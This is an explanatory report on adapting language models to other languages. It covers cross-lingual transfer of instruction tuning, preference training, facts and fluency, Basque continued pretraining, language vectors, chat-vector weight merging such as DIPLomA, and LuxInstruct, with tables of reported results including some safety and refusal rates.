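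English SFT made the model worse at replying in the language users wrote in. The multilingual version did much better, even though 90% of its SFT data was still English and most of the rest was machine-translated. The result also suggests that multilingual pretraining alone doesn't prevent the problem, since Cohere designed Command R for use in many languages.

For English requests, SFT on English alone raised the share of answers in the right language from 1.1% to 78.3%, and adding other languages brought no further gain. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the model mainly needs to learn to obey English instructions such as "Reply in French", which it can learn from English data as well as from any other.

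Llama 2 followed instructions about the answer's language less reliably. When an English request ended with an instruction to answer in French, Portuguese or Russian, Chirkova and Nikoulina's main model did so 47% of the time, compared with 79% when the request was in Russian and asked for French, Portuguese or German. English requests seem to make this model more likely to answer in English, even when they explicitly ask for another language. A developer who wants letters in Ukrainian may therefore get better results by translating the request first.

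### Preference training and safety

In the Command R experiment, preference training made the model more likely to follow an English instruction to use another language, but it also put more stray words into the answers. In the English-only version, the share of same-language answers without stray words fell from 96.2% to 90.9%. That share also fell in the multilingual version, although half of its preference data was in other languages. Developers should therefore check for stray words again after preference training, even if SFT has stopped the model from writing whole answers in the wrong language.

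Preference training normally requires people to compare answers, and few developers can pay for that in dozens of languages. An English reward model might score Spanish answers instead. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained reward models on comparisons in one language and used them to train language models in another, on summarization and open-ended conversation. In the best cases, people preferred the resulting models to ones without preference training more than 70% of the time. A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language.

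A reward model could plausibly recognise an irrelevant or incomplete answer in a language it hasn't been trained on. It is probably less reliable on grammar and style, because comparisons of English answers don't train it to penalise clumsy Spanish.

The most encouraging safety result comes from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They applied DPO, using only English data, to mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. The probability that the model would continue a text in a toxic way fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. They contrast this with earlier studies, in which other kinds of safety training carried over only to a limited extent.

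Refusing a dangerous request is harder than continuing a text without insults, because the model has to understand the request in the user's language and recognise the harm in it. With URIAL's prompt, refusals were much less reliable in Spanish than in English and French, and refusals learned from English training could be equally uneven. The near-perfect harmlessness scores in Chirkova and Nikoulina's test don't show whether a model would refuse dangerous requests, because it can answer requests for recipes and emails harmlessly without refusing any.

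More recent work uses a model's English answers to guide its training in other languages. In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) have a tuned model write 30 answers to the same question in each language. They pick the English answer that agrees best with the other English answers. In each other language, they use the answer most similar to that English one as the preferred example for DPO and the least similar as the rejected one.

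They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a version of this method that had access to the correct solutions, using mathematics questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian. Average accuracy in those languages rose from 64.3% to 72.3%. It also rose from 53.3% to 59.4% across five languages that weren't in the training data. Among these, Japanese rose from 49.2% to 58.8%, but Thai only from 58.8% to 59.2%.

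Mathematics suits this method because the right answer is the same in every language. For a question about tenants' rights, the Ukrainian answer closest to the English one might describe the law in the wrong country. The experiments also don't include refusals, so a developer has to test those in each language.

### Transfer of a skill or of a format

When English training raises a model's score on a Hebrew test, the model may have improved at Hebrew, or it may only have learned the test's answer format. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried to separate these explanations by training on Arabic. If knowledge of the language carries over, Arabic should help most with related languages such as Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese. If the model only learns the format, Japanese, Korean and French should benefit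 just as much.

Seven models were fine-tuned on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, each with four possible answers, to reply with a single digit. The test had 100 questions in each of the six other languages. Some of the original models were also tested without fine-tuning and were allowed to reason in writing before choosing a digit.

| Average accuracy in six languages | Original model | After Arabic training | Reasoning, no training |
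|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0% | 76.8% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Models that started with low scores improved a great deal, both in languages related to Arabic and in unrelated ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, Hebrew gained 44 points and French 33. With starting scores taken into account, the related languages gained 8.2 points less than the others. Reasoning helped the same two models by similar amounts, so they must already have been able to understand the passages. They had trouble answering immediately with a digit.

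The evidence is good for this kind of test but doesn't extend far beyond it. Qwen3-8B-Base is the only true base model of the seven, and it hardly changed. The instruction at the top of each question was always in Arabic, so part of the gain may come from learning to follow that one instruction. The written reasoning often stated the answer outright, so it is a less independent check. Some link between low starting scores and large gains would appear in any case, because a low score leaves more room to improve and a score that is low by chance tends to rise on a second test.

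However, other experiments point the same way. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, extra training languages helped with conversation but not with multiple-choice questions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to ready-made answers, so the model didn't need to know any format. Instruction tuning brought no measurable gain on that test.

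In *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained versions of mT5, a multilingual model, on either English or Korean tasks and tested them on new kinds of task in the other language. The training transferred in both directions. Results improved further when the test instructions matched the language and style of the training instructions, for example when an English-trained model got Korean material with English instructions. Models trained in the other language then did about as well as those trained in the language of the test, so some of what they had learned was evidently tied to the wording of the instructions. The choice of training tasks also mattered, since training on the English collection particularly helped with completing sentences in both languages.

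A developer can check what fine-tuning taught by giving the original base model a few examples of the answer format. If it then scores as well as the tuned model, the training mainly taught the format. That may be enough for an assistant, because a base model that already writes good Ukrainian mostly needs to learn to answer requests in Ukrainian instead of continuing them. But a higher test score isn't evidence that the model now knows more Ukrainian.

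### Facts and fluency

Habits that don't depend on the language carry over most easily. For instance, the special token that ends an answer is the same in English and Ukrainian, so a model can learn when to stop from English examples. Facts carry over less easily, because the pretraining data may cover a Polish town only in Polish, or American football almost only in English.

In *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models can use a fact in one language after learning it in another. They invented 400 places and assigned each to one of 20 invented continents, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. For each pair of languages, they fine-tuned a model on translations of all the names, all 400 facts in English, and half of the facts in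 the second language. Then they tested the model on the other half in the second language.

A model that connected its knowledge across languages would get these right, since it had learned the fact in English and knew what the names were in both languages. The measure is

ratio = (facts correct in both languages / facts correct in English) − 0.05

where 0.05 is the rate of success from guessing, and negative results count as zero. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the ratio was 0.12 in French, 0.08 in German and 0.005 in Russian. In Hebrew, Japanese and Chinese it was zero. BLOOMZ, a model tuned on many languages, reached 0.135 in French but only 0.02 in German.

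These models learned the facts in a short round of LoRA training, and facts that appear in many contexts during pretraining may be easier to use in another language. But although the models knew many real facts in several languages, the researchers suspect the models had mostly learned them separately in each one. Multilingual instruction tuning hardly improved the models' ability to use facts learned in one language in another.

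That would explain why none of Chirkova and Nikoulina's changes improved factual accuracy. They mention a workaround from earlier research, training a model to write its answer in English first and then translate it for the user. The model can then use what it knows in English, but the answers take longer to write, and the training data must include both languages.

Fluency also depends on the model's pretraining data. The main Llama 2 model scored 1.90 for fluency in French and 1.93 in Portuguese, but 1.59 in Russian, where its output sometimes included nonexistent words. Adding translated instructions to the training data raised the average for the three languages only from 1.81 to 1.82. Further pretraining may help more. Tower scored 1.94, compared with 1.88 for the Llama 2 model it started from, though with so few answers the difference could be due to chance. Both scores are for languages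 with billions of tokens in Llama 2's pretraining data, where there was little room for improvement.

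## Languages with little text in pretraining

Llama 2 did not produce good Hebrew translations, either when given opening words or after English fine-tuning. When a base model was trained on so little text in a language, the developer first has to train it on more, usually hundreds of millions of words. The developer can then get it to follow instructions by using English examples, or by using arithmetic on the weights to transfer the ability from an existing tuned model.

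### Is the language missing, or the instruction following?

To tell weak Basque from weak instruction following, a tester needs tasks that a base model can attempt without following instructions.

The simplest test is to give the model the first paragraph of a recent newspaper article and have a native speaker read the continuation. Translation to and from English, with a few example translations in the prompt, gives more detail. Translating into English mainly tests whether the model understands the language, while translating from English tests whether the model can write it. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. *LuxInstruct* found that GPT-4.1 mini understood Luxembourgish well enough to pick out useful passages but couldn't reliably write it.

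| Continuation | Into English | Out of English | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Instruction following |
| Poor | Good | Poor | The model reads the language but can't write it |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The model barely knows the language |

A grammar test is even easier to run, because the model doesn't have to write anything. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test in Basque. The Llama 3.1 8B base model preferred the correct sentence 74.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a multiple-choice reading test, with five examples in the prompt, it scored 61.6% in Basque and 87.8% in English. So it understood a fair amount of Basque, but its grammar was weak.

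Safety tests are a poor guide here, because a model that doesn't understand a harmful request may answer with harmless nonsense. Sainz and colleagues found that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to only 8% of unsafe Basque requests, and attributed this to poor comprehension. Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, rated only 7% of the same model's answers to harmful Basque requests as safe. The two studies used different requests and scored the answers differently. The rating instructions in *DIPLomA* had a separate category for answers that nobody could assess, so nonsense may not have counted as safe.

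### Language vectors

Before paying for more training, a developer can try to push the model towards the language while it runs. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, do this with a "language vector". They run the same examples through the model in English and in the target language, record the internal state h at one layer, and average the differences over N pairs:

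v = (1/N) · Σ (h_target − h_English)

When the model later reads a prompt, they add the vector to its state at that layer, usually with a multiplier:

h′ = h + α · v

The weights stay the same, so this is elicitation. It needs parallel examples in the two languages and some test questions for choosing the layer, the strength α and the part of the prompt to change.

The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt contained six worked examples with all the reasoning in English.

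| Language of the problem | English examples | English examples and vector | Examples in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 languages | 61.0% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Swahili | 56.0% | 65.5% | 66.7% |
| Basque | 32.1% | 36.9% | 52.4% |
| Spanish | 77.4% | 76.2% | 78.6% |

With the vector, accuracy in Swahili was almost as high as with real Swahili examples, but in Basque the vector closed less than a quarter of the gap. The percentages are consistent with a test of 84 problems per language, so the Basque gain would be four more correct answers. Random vectors of the same size raised the average to 62.4%, which suggests that some of the benefit is unrelated to language.

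All three models in the study were instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether language vectors help a base model. They also don't show whether a vector improves a model's writing, since the tasks only required a number or a choice between labels. A fixed shift seems unlikely to supply words and grammar that a model never learned.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining on the target language needs a lot of ordinary text. Basque makes up only about 0.03% of Common Crawl, according to *Merge and Conquer* (Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues, 2026). Sainz and colleagues trained Latxa, the Basque version of Llama 3.1, on 4.3 million documents, including news, Wikipedia articles and filtered web pages, with a total of about 1.2 billion words, or 3.5 billion tokens. Training the 8B model took 960 GPU hours, or about 30 hours on 32 GPUs.

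| Basque tests | Llama 3.1 8B base | After Basque text |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 74.1% | 92.5% |
| Knowledge of Basque culture | 43.7% | 65.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 61.6% | 75.2% |
| School mathematics | 26.4% | 36.0% |
| Average of 14 tests | 48.4% | 61.4% |

The gain in local knowledge is as important as the gain in grammar. Little English text covers Basque singers or village festivals, so the model could hardly have learned about them without Basque sources.

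Training a model on one language can make it forget others, so developers try to prevent this by mixing in some English. Sarasua and colleagues compared two Basque versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on 20% English and the other on Basque alone. After they added instruction following to both, the models did about equally well on Basque requests (72% and 70% correct). On English requests, the model trained with some English got 76% right, while the Basque-only model got only 10%. The mixture doesn't need a lot of English text. Hugging Face's *Llama-eus-8B-DIPLomA* page lists 300 million English tokens alongside 531 million Basque words.

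The result is still a base model. Sainz and colleagues left Latxa's base version out of their human evaluation because it couldn't follow instructions. Demonstrations help, but Ponce and Etchegoyhen found that even with three, the base version's answers were clearly worse than the tuned version's.

### Adding instruction following by arithmetic

If a company has published both a base model and its tuned version, the difference between their weights records everything that fine-tuning changed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, add this difference to a base model that has had continued pretraining in another language:

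τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

θ_new = θ_language + τ

Each θ is the full list of a model's weights, and τ is the chat vector. Here is the calculation for an imaginary model with three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Tuned model | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chat vector (tuned minus base) | +0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Base model after Basque text | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
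| Basque model plus chat vector | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Training on Basque text mainly changed the second weight and fine-tuning mainly changed the third, so the new model keeps both changes. The two kinds of training conflict at the first weight, which Basque training lowered by 0.05 and fine-tuning raised by 0.10. The method works to the extent that such conflicts are rare or harmless, which can't be determined from the formula.

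Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text and added the chat vector from Meta's chat version. They also tried the method on Chinese-LLaMA, an existing Chinese model. For comparison, they tested versions conventionally fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. The data for the Traditional Chinese model was about 80,000 pairs that GPT-4 had written, plus some translation and summarisation data. GPT-4 gave answers to 80 Chinese questions a score out of 10, and a language identifier checked how many of the answers were in Chinese.

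| After Chinese text | Traditional Chinese, score | Traditional Chinese, in Chinese | Chinese-LLaMA, score | Chinese-LLaMA, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | 7.03 | 92.5% | 7.07 | 65.0% |
| Chinese fine-tuning | 6.13 | 98.8% | 7.58 | 100% |
| Both | 7.37 | 98.8% | 7.86 | 66.3% |
| Half the chat vector | not reported | not reported | 4.61 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning and half the chat vector | not reported | not reported | 7.89 | 100% |

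Adding a chat vector made without Chinese instructions worked about as well as fine-tuning on Chinese instructions, doing better in one case and worse in the other. But the scores overstate how well Chinese-LLaMA did with the full vector. It scored 7.07 even though about a third of its answers weren't in Chinese, and on safety questions only 20.9% were in Chinese. Halving the vector fixed the language problem but made the model much worse at following instructions, unless it had also been fine-tuned on Chinese instructions.

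The chat vector also carried over some of Meta's safety training. Adding it to the Traditional Chinese model after fine-tuning reduced unsafe answers from 66.0% to 7.5% on prompts about insults, and from 37.5% to 2.5% on prompts about crime. In Korean, a 7B model with the chat vector scored 6.08 and always answered in Korean, while one with conventional fine-tuning scored 4.15. All of these ratings are automatic.

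### DIPLomA and smaller languages

Sarasua and colleagues tested the same idea in Basque, with native speakers as judges. They continued from Llama-eus, a Llama 3.1 8B base model with extra Basque training, and added Meta's fine-tuning with an adjustable strength:

W_new = W_language + α · (W_tuned − W_base)

They compared it with models they fine-tuned on 261,000 machine-translated Basque instruction pairs, mixed with English ones. The table gives the percentage of good answers. People judged the Basque answers, and GPT-4o judged the English ones.

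| Model | Followed Basque request | Good Basque | Safe in Basque | Followed English request | Safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 37 | 7 | 81 | 94 |
| The same, with translated instructions | 45 | 58 | 23 | 77 | 90 |
| Llama-eus with translated instructions | 42 | 76 | 5 | 63 | 15 |
| DIPLomA (α = 1) | 69 | 79 | 55 | 76 | 94 |

DIPLomA's 24-point lead in following requests is large enough to take seriously, even with only 100 test requests. Llama-eus with translated instructions wrote good Basque but was much less useful and almost never refused harmful requests, probably because the translated data contained few refusals. Even DIPLomA gave a safe answer only 55% of the time, which is too low for a public service.

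The best strength, α, depends on whether the developer cares more about good Basque or about following requests. With α = 0.6, the share of answers in good Basque rose from 79% to 88%, but the model followed requests best at α = 1. A developer should therefore test several values with native speakers, which requires no extra training.

The method helped small models less. By GPT-4o's count, the 1B version of Llama followed 9% of Basque requests and the 3B version 40%, compared with 72% for the 8B version. A 2B Gemma model reached 52%, so size isn't the only factor. The 8B Llama also improved from 11% to 73% in Welsh after training on 389 million words, and from 12% to 61% in Swahili after training on 490 million. Nobody who speaks either language checked those answers, and the test requests came from Google Translate.

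The chat vector and DIPLomA need no instruction data in the target language, but they change the weights and reuse Meta's existing fine-tuning, including its preference training, so they aren't pure elicitation. A successful result shows that a model can learn a language and instruction following separately, but not that the base model could already follow instructions.

Valero and colleagues use this separation to avoid repeating the language training. A language community trains a base model on its language once, then merges it with each improved instruction-tuned version that a company releases for the same base. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3 models on Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, with about 3.5 billion tokens for each language. They report that the merged models followed instructions in the new languages with much less computation than conventional adaptation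 requires, and that one model could support several languages. A new generation of base models would still require new language training.

### How the arithmetic fails

Both models must have the same architecture, and their weights are harder to add if developers have expanded one model's vocabulary. When Huang and colleagues transferred a chat vector to Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral 7B, they had to leave out the input and output word layers because their sizes differed. The resulting model still scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own tuned version. The method can't be used with a model whose developers keep either the base or the tuned weights private.

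Too little pretraining text is a more serious obstacle. In *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong (2026) trained a small multilingual model separately on text in four African languages and on English summarisation, then combined the resulting changes to the model. They scored its summaries by how many short character sequences they shared with reference summaries.

| Summarisation score | Amharic | Swahili | Yoruba |
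|---|---|---|---|
| English task training only | 2.1 | 16.9 | 18.9 |
| Language change added | 7.5 | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Conflicting changes removed | 11.6 | 23.8 | 17.8 |

Yoruba had the smallest corpus, about 5 million tokens compared with 25 million for Swahili, and simple addition nearly halved its score. The researchers suggest that the language change was noisy because there was so little text. The method in the last row keeps only the largest fifth of each set of changes and, where the two pull a weight in opposite directions, uses only the stronger one. In the three-weight example above, that would drop the Basque change to the first weight. This method recovered most of the Yoruba score but still did slightly worse than leaving the language change out. These models were built for single tasks, and two of the three rows come from one training run, so the results are a reason for caution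 with small corpora, but they don't reliably measure the effect in chat models.

Merging may also disturb a heavily tuned model. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) trained base models on English mathematics and added the resulting parameter changes to the models' tuned versions. Average accuracy rose from 16.8% to 18.0% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 41.3% to 38.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers prevented the loss by giving less weight in training to tokens that had low probability under the tuned model. That remedy might not suit a new language, because most of the correct tokens would have low probability under the tuned model.

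The same arithmetic can transfer narrower skills. Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, added the weight changes from English reasoning training to a Japanese model, which then solved 10 of 30 competition problems in Japanese instead of 4. They ran the test only once and counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

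### Which ingredients mattered in Basque

Creating instruction data is the most laborious option. Sainz and colleagues examined how much such data adds once a developer has enough plain text, using 18 versions of an 8B model. They started from Llama 3.1's base model, Latxa's base model or the tuned Llama 3.1. They then trained each on some combination of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions, leaving out combinations that would repeat earlier training.

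The tuned Llama generated its own training data, a choice meant to avoid importing knowledge from a stronger model. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, it produced a request and then an answer. Latxa's base model, prompted with a few examples, translated a million of these English pairs into Basque. The translations were mostly good but sometimes changed the task. For instance, a request to translate a sentence into English became a request to translate it into Basque.

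About 1,680 Basque speakers then compared answers from pairs of models over 14 days. They made 12,890 judgements, rating content and language separately. The researchers offered prizes for taking part, and had to ban some people who were clicking through carelessly to win them. They turned the judgements into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

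score = 1000 + 400 · θ

The table shows the main combinations. Most human scores have a margin of error of 10 to 15 points.

| Starting model | Basque text added | Instructions added | Basque benchmarks | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Llama | No | None | 51.8% | 722 |
| Tuned Llama | No | English and Basque | 57.5% | 936 |
| Tuned Llama | Yes | None | 62.7% | 942 |
| Tuned Llama | Yes | English | 64.2% | 1038 |
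| Tuned Llama | Yes | Basque | 63.7% | 1050 |
| Tuned Llama | Yes | English and Basque | 64.2% | 1050 |
| Base Llama | No | English and Basque | 54.3% | 915 |
| Base Llama | Yes | English | 60.9% | 1017 |
| Base Llama | Yes | Basque | 59.0% | 985 |
| Base Llama | Yes | English and Basque | 61.2% | 1025 |
| Latxa base | Already trained on it | English and Basque | 61.0% | 1008 |

The best versions beat the original tuned model by 328 points. People would prefer them 69% of the time according to the published formula. The more common version of this scale, which uses powers of 10 instead of e, would give 87%.

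Basque text made the largest difference, adding about 110 points with both sets of instructions, whether training started from the base or the tuned Llama. The translated instructions taught the base model some Basque, raising its grammar score from 74.1% to 84.1%, but its score on Basque culture stayed at about 43%. That makes sense, because the translations covered only what the English model had written about.

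When the starting model was already instruction-tuned and the training data included Basque text, the language of the instructions made little difference. The model scored 1038 with English instructions alone and 1050 with Basque ones, a difference within the margin of error. With no instructions, it scored nearly 100 points lower, because training on plain text somewhat weakened its ability to follow instructions. Its benchmark scores, however, fell by only about 1.5 points. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a developer who relied on them could release a knowledgeable but unhelpful model.

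Sainz and colleagues consider the advantage of starting from an instruction-tuned model their most important finding. Tuned models scored higher than base models with every set of instructions, but when the instructions included English, the lead was only 21 to 25 points and the margins of error slightly overlapped. Tuned models also gained about 3 points on benchmarks. The study found no benefit from training on Basque text first and instructions afterwards, so a developer can mix the two in one training run.

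That may explain a disagreement with Huang and colleagues, who found that training a chat model on Chinese text and then on Chinese instructions gave worse results (6.46) than adding the chat vector at the end (7.37). Their first stage of training, on Chinese text, included no instructions.

Starting from a tuned model also preserved more of its safety training. On a small set of unsafe Basque requests, the version built from base Llama gave harmful answers 44% of the time, compared with 24% for the version built from tuned Llama. Both were trained on Basque text and English instructions. The corresponding 70B model gave harmful answers 4% of the time.

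The 70B model scored 1141 in human evaluations, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1153) and GPT-4o (1188), leading commercial models of 2024. It matched both on the quality of its Basque alone. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, and the 8B version took about 1,900. The 8B model got worse in other languages, dropping from 77.0% to 74.4% on English benchmarks and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Spanish ones. The Spanish drop matters because most Basque speakers in Spain also use Spanish.

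Sainz and colleagues tested only one language, Basque, and one model family. They chose Basque partly because it has just enough text for this kind of training, and they warn that their conclusions may not hold for languages with much less.

### Native answers with English instructions

Machine translation into a language requires a system that can write it well, and many languages have no such system. *LuxInstruct* avoids this problem by using text that people wrote in Luxembourgish as the answers. GPT-4.1 mini picked out passages from Luxembourgish Wikipedia and wrote an English instruction that each passage could answer, so the model had to read Luxembourgish but not write it. The researchers made more instruction-answer pairs from news articles and a dictionary, such as an English article paired with a Luxembourgish headline.

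They then tested whether English or Luxembourgish instructions work better when paired with the same kind of answers. They put examples in the prompts of two Gemma 3 models, and three model judges scored the models' answers to 50 test instructions. The table gives scores out of 100 for prompts with eight examples, averaged over five selections of examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Fluency, 12B | Relevance, 12B | Fluency, 27B | Relevance, 27B |
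|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 69.2 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Luxembourgish instructions | 60.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 87.1 |
| English instructions | 63.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 89.3 |

English instructions scored 2 to 4 points higher than Luxembourgish ones produced by GPT-4.5. The researchers take this as support for cross-lingual instruction tuning, but they measured answer quality only with examples in a prompt, not after fine-tuning. Luxembourgish instructions from native speakers might also have done better than GPT-4.5's.

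Writing the requests in English avoids the cost of a translator and doesn't seem to do any harm. A developer with a collection of letters in Luxembourgish could write an English request for each one and train on the pairs. The collection would need to be varied, though. *LuxInstruct* covers only seven types of task, including headlines, paraphrases and example sentences for dictionary words, and a model trained mostly on those may not learn to give advice or hold a conversation.
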